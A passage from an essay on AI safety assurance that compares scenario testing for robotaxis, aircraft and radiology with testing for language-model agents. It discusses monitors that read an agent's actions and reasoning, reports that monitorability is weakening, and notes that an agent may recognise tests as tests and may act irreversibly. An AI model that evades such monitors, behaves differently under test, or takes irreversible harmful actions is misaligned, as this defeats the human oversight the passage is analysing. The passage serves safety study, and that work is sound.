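| Is behaviour in tests representative? | If test scenes affect the network as real ones do | Uncertain for synthetic images | At hospitals like those in the test | Often doubtful, better with replayed conversations |
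| Is there a safe fallback? | Stopping, which can itself be dangerous | Abandoning the landing, if the alarm is early | A radiologist reads the scan | Pausing, if the agent has done nothing irreversible |
| Does field feedback arrive in time? | For frequent violations, but not for rare crashes | Slowly, because each runway sees only some conditions | Often late for missed disease | Quickly for common behaviour, too late for a single serious act |

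Language-model agents are the hardest case in the table, but they have an advantage in the last row. A popular service produces more interactions in a day than a robotaxi fleet produces unusual encounters in years, and developers can grade many of those interactions automatically. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI stopped using it internally and wrote new tests based on the failures. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it safer in actual use. This is the drive/fail/fix cycle that Koopman criticises, and his heavy-tail objection applies here too. However, OpenAI's account shows that a scenario suite drawn from real incidents can predict something about behaviour outside it.

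The objection on fallbacks is more serious. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a database can't return to a minimal risk condition by stopping, so a monitor has to intervene before the action. Developers commonly use another language model as the monitor, and it reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

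Developers can make the method fit better by limiting an agent's actions instead of trying to list its inputs. Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop and can only look up an order, refund up to £100, or pass the case to an employee. Customers can still write anything, but there are few harmful outcomes: a wrong refund, a wrong refusal, or a disclosure of someone else's order. Warg and colleagues similarly propose classifying incidents by outcome. The limit on refunds also holds even if the model recognises every test as a test. An agent with open access to the internet and a company's computers can cause too many kinds of harm to list this way, so passing a suite of scenarios is much weaker evidence of safety for that agent than for a car.
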